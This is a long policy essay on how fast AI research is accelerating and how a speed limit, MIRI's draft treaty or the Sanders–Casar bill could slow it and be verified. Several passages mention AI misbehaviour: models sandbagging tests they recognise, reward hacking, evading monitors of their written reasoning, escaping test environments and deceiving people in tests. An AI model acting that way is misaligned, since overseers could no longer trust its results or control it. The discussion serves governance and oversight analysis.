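If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. However fast AI becomes at its share, the overall speedup cannot exceed five times until AI takes over some of the remaining 20 percent. Anthropic has already met such a bottleneck, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

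In November METR published an outside estimate, based on internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. According to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

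A doubling is much smaller than the eightfold rise in code, but it is the most relevant of these figures because it describes the models themselves. It supports the employees' claim that research is accelerating. The idea that this acceleration will cause further acceleration is still a forecast.

### What a speed limit would measure

Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, thinks people can keep control only if something caps the rate of progress. He does not know a good way to set such a cap, according to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*.

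One difficulty is that the parties would need a scale to measure how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no unit of AI capability represents the same amount of improvement at every level, the way a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating at any temperature. A model that rises from 40 to 50 percent on a test may have improved more or less than one that rises from 80 to 90. "Half as fast" therefore has no fixed meaning until the parties choose a scale. They could choose a crude one, as the SALT negotiators did when they counted missile launchers although the missiles differed greatly in power. Both sides then built missiles that carried several warheads each, and a crude scale for AI would likewise invite the parties to make gains that it doesn't count.

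**Training compute** is the easiest quantity to record. A developer knows how many chips it used, for how long and how efficiently, so a law could limit the size of each run or how much that size may grow in a year. A developer could evade the limit by splitting a run into smaller ones, unless the rule counted all the training behind a model. Better algorithms are the larger problem, because they let capabilities grow even when developers comply with a fixed cap.

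In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, pointed out that "most" means the company's largest models could have used more. Compute can still show which companies need monitoring, but it is a poor measure of how fast they are progressing.

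**Scores on capability tests** come closer to what matters. Individual tests soon become too easy, so Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many of them. They model the score of model *m* on test *b* as

score = σ(*a*·(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting the formula to many models and tests at once puts them all on one scale, even if no two models took the same tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind. A speed limit could be a maximum number of points a year, though the size of a point depends partly on the curve the statisticians chose.

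Such measurements can detect a change of pace but are less useful for estimating its size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin was this wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available.

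A company could keep its score down by testing a model without its best tools, or by training it to fail. A model that recognises a test might also underperform without such training. The company could also leave its best models out of the tests. Kaplan's charts in December included three models that Anthropic had not released, and the newest scored far above anything on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit that counted only released models would not have covered that model.

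### Pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI proposed

Pachocki suggested a way round some of these problems on 22 November. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

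He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants companies to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, before they reach that range. Tests made for one generation of models are usually too easy for the next, but loss has remained informative since GPT-2.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered by publishing Anthropic's own losses and explaining why loss is not enough. It does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

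| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the strongest of the four. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its score.

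Companies' losses are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently and tests on different material. Pachocki's main figures come from OpenAI's private code, which a foreign inspector could not easily obtain. He acknowledges most of these weaknesses. Loss works better as an early warning inside a company than as the only measure in an agreement.

### Measuring the research itself

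**The share of research done by AI** is closer to what worried the employees. Anthropic published an index of it in September. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August and took some part in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A law could require a review, or a slowdown, when the share led by AI passed a chosen level.

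The result depends heavily on what counts as leading. A company could have an employee approve each of Claude's plans and record the work as led by a person. It could also give people more routine tasks, which would lower AI's share without slowing research. The share also doesn't measure how fast research is moving. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no other help, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. METR's estimate was higher, which suggests that AI's help with the other tasks matters a great deal.

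**The compute given to automated research** would be harder to disguise by changing job titles. Large companies use software to assign chips to jobs, and its records could show how many chip-hours went to AI agents working on new models. Anthropic has begun to publish related figures. Infobae reports that 6 percent of the company's research compute went to safety in one week of July. Anthropic also examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running simultaneously on its internal platform. A limit could cap the chip-hours that agents spend on making models more capable, without restricting safety research or customer use.

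The company would have to sort its jobs into those categories, and many belong in both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A company might call such work safety research, or run its research agents through an ordinary customer account. Even an honest company would get more research from each chip-hour as its agents improved, so the cap would have to fall over time. Still, this measure deserves more attention than it has had, because an inspector could check the company's explanation against the computer's records.

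Kaplan would combine capability tests with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, embedded outside auditors, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor. A company could cheat on one of these measures fairly easily, but it would be much harder to keep all of them consistent with each other.

### Starting, certifying and ending a slowdown

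Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The employees' statement specifies none of these, and later proposals specify them only in part. Pachocki's trigger would be an agreed level of loss and other measurements, but he named neither the first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

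A trigger also needs someone independent to judge whether it has been met, but under a voluntary policy the company judges itself. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in research. After METR's November report, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

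Embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates to judge whether a company has kept to a speed limit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have them test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. They would need better measurements than they have now to do the same for a speed limit. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, an evaluator could not tell whether a company had kept to a limit of 1.5 times the earlier pace.

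The public could not check the evaluator's reasoning either. McCandlish defends Anthropic's cuts to the METR report by arguing that an explanation of the speed-up would show others how to achieve it. That fear is reasonable, and it would be stronger if the reader were a rival government. An international referee would have to see the evidence and persuade states that could not see it.

Pachocki proposes ending a slowdown when researchers reach a milestone in people's ability to understand and monitor AI, such as developing a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. Nobody knows when they will reach it, and the present method may be getting worse. Kaplan concedes that stronger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when asked to. He still expects monitors to catch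 specific misbehaviour, such as escapes from a test environment, if developers improve the monitors along with the models.

A fixed waiting period avoids the need to agree on a milestone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. If a company needs *T* days to produce each new model and then waits *w* days, its pace falls to *T*/(*T* + *w*) of what it was. With *T* at 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves 87 percent of the original pace and a 90-day wait leaves half. If automation cut *T* to 30 days, the 90-day wait would leave a quarter, so the rule would slow a company more as its research sped up. The actual effect would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

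Dates are also easier to check than rates of progress, provided outsiders can see them. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can see them at Anthropic. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day rule, and the company decides which work qualifies.

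## A draft treaty that caps computing power

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI, whose leaders are among the AI companies' harshest critics, published a draft treaty that specifies a limit, an enforcer and a condition for ending a slowdown. The employees' statement of July 2026 included none of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles and gives a legal precedent for nearly every one. It proposes that the United States and China stop developing more capable general AI, possibly for decades, and get the rest of the world to stop too. People could still use existing models.

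The case for such a strict treaty rests on the risk of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance, which they say many experts accept, would justify the treaty, because regulators forbid far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. The 2023 survey they cite shows less agreement than that suggests, since only 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. But even a 1 percent chance would be far above the risk the nuclear industry is allowed to impose on the public.

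### A council of two governments

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They therefore propose that the two governments lead a coalition and bring in other countries with a bargain like that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, but would refuse to sell them to countries outside the coalition.

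An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body below it would track chips, review training runs and decide which research to restrict. The body's director could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Such a change would be very fast for arms control, given that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not amended it in more than fifty years.

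Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. They suggest doing the same for chip factories.

### What developers could still train

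The draft sorts training runs by size. Anyone could carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to submit the code and data in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

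A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of older models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are open-weight, so governments cannot recall them but can try to stop people from substantially improving them.

The ban would start well below the amount of compute companies were already using to train models. The largest training runs of 2025 used about a hundred times the threshold, and even the relatively cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for a limit below existing levels, since it made the leading navies scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead and leave a wide margin.

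To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every country would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared data centre where inspectors could monitor its use. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

The size of the largest unmonitored cluster follows from the training thresholds. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them need

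10^22 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^5 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the point where supervision starts. They need two years to reach the ban. But two dozen such clusters working together could get there in a month. The draft therefore forbids owners to link small clusters, and also bans research into training models across scattered sites.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by some factor *f* each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates *f* at about 6. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP will achieve in two years what takes 6^2 × 10^24, or 3.6 × 10^25, FLOP today. After about two years and seven months, it will achieve what takes 10^26 FLOP today, so an unchanged cap of 10^24 FLOP would then allow models as capable as today's frontier.

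Scher and colleagues use the older estimate of a threefold gain each year, which would delay that point to a little over four years. MIRI's highest estimate, sixtyfold, would bring it forward to just over a year. A commenter on MIRI's post objected that the high figures depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. That objection seems fair if sixtyfold is meant to measure progress in the best algorithms. But treaty drafters also need to consider how quickly others can match a compute-intensive model using much less compute, and the higher figures may be relevant to that.

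The draft's own cap has probably weakened already. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were just over the cap, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the sixfold rate has held since then, a developer could now match both models while staying under the cap.

A cap might slow algorithmic progress as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, so a cap would slow both and partly offset the erosion. But the model assumes that AI cannot keep improving itself through software alone, and such self-improvement is one of the dangers the treaty is supposed to prevent. The MIRI cap also limits the size of each run, not the number of runs. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^22 FLOP experiment every two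 minutes, so researchers would have plenty of compute for experiments if the treaty allowed them.

One remedy is to keep lowering the cap. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed this in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), two years before the MIRI draft. He also proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, because he expected dangerous systems to need less and less compute.

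At a sixfold annual rate, keeping the ban equally strict would mean lowering its threshold from 10^24 operations to about 3 × 10^22 in two years, and to 10^21 in less than four. A single H100 can perform 10^21 operations in twelve days. Instead of a few hundred data centres, inspectors would then have to watch individual machines and eventually ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

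### Restricting research

They would instead try to keep *f* close to 1 by stopping the research that raises it. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, so a cap without such a ban could leave most of that progress untouched. Algorithms can also improve suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. Another invention like that could make the treaty ineffective with little warning, as could a method of building AI that hardly needs specialised chips.

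The ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. It would have to cover much more than algorithms, because better data also reduces the compute a model needs, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. The technical body would decide which restricted work to monitor and which to forbid, and members could not fund, publish or teach the forbidden work.

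Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend the treaty's restrictions only as necessary. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. It is unclear whether the US Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive* to stop the magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. Restricting AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field, since the mathematics behind a more efficient language model is also useful in statistics, engineering and biology.

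Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. Until 1996 the United States classified strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Programmers spread it around the world anyway, and a federal judge ruled that source code counts as speech under the constitution. Encryption software was a finished product that anyone could copy, like an open-weight model. Controls on unfinished research may work better, because most scientists want a paid career, and a ban would make that hard to find in this field.

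The number of people to watch depends on how widely the ban applies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. National agencies could interview these people and track where they work, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know enough to experiment. Foreign intelligence services would probably notice a secret project with hundreds of staff and thousands of chips, but they might miss three people with a new idea and a few ordinary computers.

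The greater difficulty in late 2026 is that AI models can now do AI research themselves. The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's measure, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's research and development. A permitted model in a declared data centre could now be doing forbidden research, which would look like ordinary customer use to an inspector who checks only for training. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also need to control what models do after training, which requires more intrusive inspection. A treaty signed today would probably need those controls and inspections from the start.

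### What would happen to a violator

The MIRI draft sets short deadlines for responding to alleged violations. An accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

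If these fail, any member may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The attacking state must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. These rules would also apply to countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They argue that stating such threats, which treaties usually leave unspoken, makes deterrence clearer and allows the treaty to limit the use of force.

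This might work against a small country. The procedure has a serious flaw when used against the United States or China, because the council acts only by consensus and each could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, if either country suspected the other of a violation and met a veto, it could rely on its spies, resume its own AI development, or attack a nuclear-armed state. Their agreement would therefore depend on reciprocity, as most arms control does.

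Reciprocity works best when cheating takes a long time, and here it might not. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in twelve days. They considered destroying the world's AI chips, which could mean a violator needs a decade or more, but rejected this because it would also end the use of existing models. They are optimistic that strong monitoring and a willingness to act would be enough. That is plausible for stopping a training run that takes several months, but much less plausible for one that could finish before the council had an answer to its complaint.

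Leaving this treaty would be harder than leaving any existing arms-control treaty. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and it would still face protective actions if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A great power that refused to give up its chips would be far harder to stop.

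### The costs, and how Scher and colleagues defend them

The draft would deny people the benefits of more capable AI and impose large losses on companies and investors. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models and specialised tools would remain available. That would preserve some of the benefits, but fewer if the most useful tools for medicine turn out to be general models. Inspections could also expose commercial and military secrets, a risk Scher and colleagues would limit by restricting what inspectors may copy or report.

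They list the loss of the American lead as another drawback and answer it only with their general argument that a race would be worse for everyone. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Trump promising to keep the United States ahead of China and everyone else, so this objection matters a lot in Washington. Yet the treaty would at first preserve part of the lead, because American companies could keep running their best models while Chinese companies could no longer legally train models to match them. China might therefore object more strongly than the United States, much as countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty favours those that have them.

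A system that tracks chips, monitors researchers and forbids publications would also give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. But if superintelligence is much further away than they fear, the surveillance would do harm for little benefit. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards, though anyone else would find it hard to oversee the two governments at the centre.

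Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI could soon do the work of making AI safe. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be trustworthy. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents gives the optimists some support, though the agents' method transferred poorly to full-sized models. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after safety research had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that its methods worked. They also want time to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power, so the restrictions could remain even after the technical problem was solved.

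The most immediate obstacle is that neither government wants such a treaty, as Scher and colleagues admit. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and they describe steps that could lead to a treaty. The United States and China might first promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and banks. They would then make confidential reports on powerful systems and give advance notice of large training runs, and after that test chip monitoring. They would adopt the cap last. Amodei could support most of the early steps, so his disagreement with MIRI is mainly about the cap itself.

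There is some public support for a ban. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues refer to a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The people who signed it did not necessarily support limits on research or air strikes on data centres.

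### An earlier treaty and a bill in Congress

Miotti's 2023 treaty is shorter than MIRI's and in one respect much stricter. It would ban possessing or using any system above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing one. In 2023 that would have affected very few models, but today it would force companies to switch off many of the products they sell. MIRI's draft leaves existing models alone, which makes it easier to accept but creates the risk that those models will do forbidden research.

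Miotti is less specific about enforcement. Governments would report large concentrations of chips, prepare and test plans for halting a dangerous training run, and set up a hotline between leaders. They would refer suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. They would later negotiate the creation of an inspection agency, which could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

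On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is aimed at what AI can do. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In March he had tried to limit hardware instead, with a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards.

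| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Sanders and Casar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty | Treaty | US law |
| Main ban | Developing, owning or using systems above 10^24 FLOP | New training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Superintelligence, and abilities that could lead to it |
| Allowed under supervision | Systems above 10^21 FLOP | Training above 10^22 FLOP | Advanced AI, after a pause |
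| Answer to better algorithms | Lower the thresholds | Restrict research and revise the thresholds | Define the ban by capability |
| Enforcer | An agency to be negotiated | A technical body under a US–Chinese council | A new federal department |

The definition changed within three weeks. The first summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Some would say current models already do that. The sponsors' later announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

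Better algorithms do not weaken a ban of this kind, but a developer may not know it has broken the law until it has trained the model. The bill tries to address this by also banning "precursor" characteristics. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Models already on sale have deceived people in tests, so a strict reading of the bill might outlaw them.

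The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and obtain approval before releasing it. MeriTalk reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that companies could be forced to dissolve, a "corporate death penalty". These penalties are easier to enforce than anything in the two treaties, because American courts already have jurisdiction over the companies and people involved.

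Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, preferred a more measured approach, though it praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously.

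Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence, but the pause would take effect even without one. If Scher and colleagues are right that an American halt alone would gain about six months, China could catch up before the new department finished writing its rules.

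## How compliance could be checked

If China and the United States agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, but the information that proved it might also help a rival win an arms race or a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, see this trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can detect cheating without learning so much that a country that complies becomes vulnerable.

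Governments have had good reason to fear that inspections will be used for spying. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. In the talks that led to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests, American officials wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected spying and would accept no more than three. As War on the Rocks recounts, the treaty left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive checks.

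The trade-off is worse for AI than for missiles because an inspector could carry off the secrets more easily. A frontier model fits on a few hard drives, and a research idea worth months of progress may fit on a page. Compliance is also harder to prove, because a country that promises to stay under a cap has to show that none of its chips were used to break it, including chips the other side doesn't know about.

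*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Governments must find every large collection of chips, account for all the work that known data centres do, confirm that developers trained and ran their models as they declared, and test whether those models meet the rules. Anyone trying to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers' own reports are no substitute for these outside checks.

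### How many chips inspectors have to find

The size of the search depends on the limit. In real training, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 40 percent of its rated speed. A run of *C* FLOP on *N* chips therefore takes

*C* / (*N* × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

This gives the following times for the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The electricity figures are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

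| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 5 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 100 | 9½ months | 140 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 140 megawatts |

If owners had to register only clusters of 1,000 chips or more, someone with 999 chips could break the cap in a month without registering. Governments that want at least a year to discover an unregistered cluster would have to require registration above about 80 chips. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips, which would give governments five years, or two if the chips somehow ran at their full rated speed.

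Even five years is too optimistic, because the owner could wait for better algorithms. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the quickest plan for someone with 16 chips is to leave them idle for about fifteen months and then train for about seven. The resulting model would match one that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, but the run would use only about a ninth as much compute, which is below the cap. MIRI's draft would still require approval for the run, but inspectors could enforce that only if they knew about it.

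The register should count computing power instead of chips, since newer chips do more than twice the work of an H100. It also has to show how many chips each owner has in total, because an owner might link small clusters.

### Finding the chips

Governments could start by counting advanced AI chips at the few factories that make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. Few organisations handle the chips, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to find, and many small ones may soon be able to train a model together.

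Manufacturers and customs offices already hold many of the records needed for an international register of chips, but no such register exists. It would reveal who is buying chips and how many, which armies and companies would prefer to hide. Buyers could evade it by smuggling chips, using shell companies or drawing on stockpiles from before the agreement. It would also need the cooperation of Chinese factories that make chips for Huawei. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so governments may have to track these cards too, or limit what they can do.

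Small gaps in the records matter a great deal under a low cap. Suppose the industry sells five million AI chips in a year and the register misses one in a thousand. Those 5,000 chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run every six days.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location by having a server send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds (2 each way) is at most 400 kilometres away by cable. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. This is one of the least revealing methods, because using several servers in different places shows inspectors roughly where the chip is but nothing about what it does.

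The method's weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can install it in another device and leave that device where the chip is supposed to be. Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs better protection against tampering, in new chips or in a second processor fitted beside existing ones. For now, the method may catch a smuggler, but a government could probably defeat it.

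Satellites and power records can reveal a large data centre without the owner's permission. A site with 100,000 chips needs a big cooling plant and as much electricity as a small city, and is hard to hide during construction. Lamberth and Scharre note that the SALT and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties relied on each side's own intelligence in this way. The method works today and reveals little secret information. But a cluster of 1,000 chips uses only about as much electricity as 1,200 American homes, and its owner could put it in a factory or an ordinary data centre. Satellite images also cannot show whether chips are training a model or answering customers. Baker and colleagues treat such images as a supplement to stronger methods.

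Visiting inspectors could count the chips, check serial numbers against factory records and install cameras to make sure none are removed, much as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start such inspections immediately. Inspectors would learn how many chips the site has and how they are arranged, and might see other equipment nearby. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to build AI facilities away from sensitive military hardware. Factory records are especially important because the obvious way to cheat is to keep chips at a site that inspectors do not know about.

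According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Even a thorough inspection therefore leaves a large gap in what inspectors know.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

One fairly simple tool is a limit on how fast data can leave a group of chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes, while 100,000 words of text take up less than a megabyte. If inspectors limited a group's outside connection to one megabyte a second, the chips could still send text answers to customers, but sending a single update would take more than two days.

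Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. They find the idea promising because inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, and only minor changes to existing technology would be required. Developers can partly get around the slow link by compressing updates and exchanging them far less often, so the limit on its speed needs a wide margin. Under MIRI's cap, the groups would also have to be smaller, since 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in seven and a half months.

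More precise tools record the calculations. Most depend on a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. A data centre can therefore hand over commitments to its code, data and models without revealing them. If it later has to give inspectors a file, they can recompute the string to check whether the file is the original.

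The owner could commit to false records, so the commitments must be tied to the work the chips did. The chips themselves could provide this link. Some Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted from outsiders and lets the chip sign a statement of which code it ran. According to the Oxford initiative, this works today on a limited scale for calculations that are not very sensitive.

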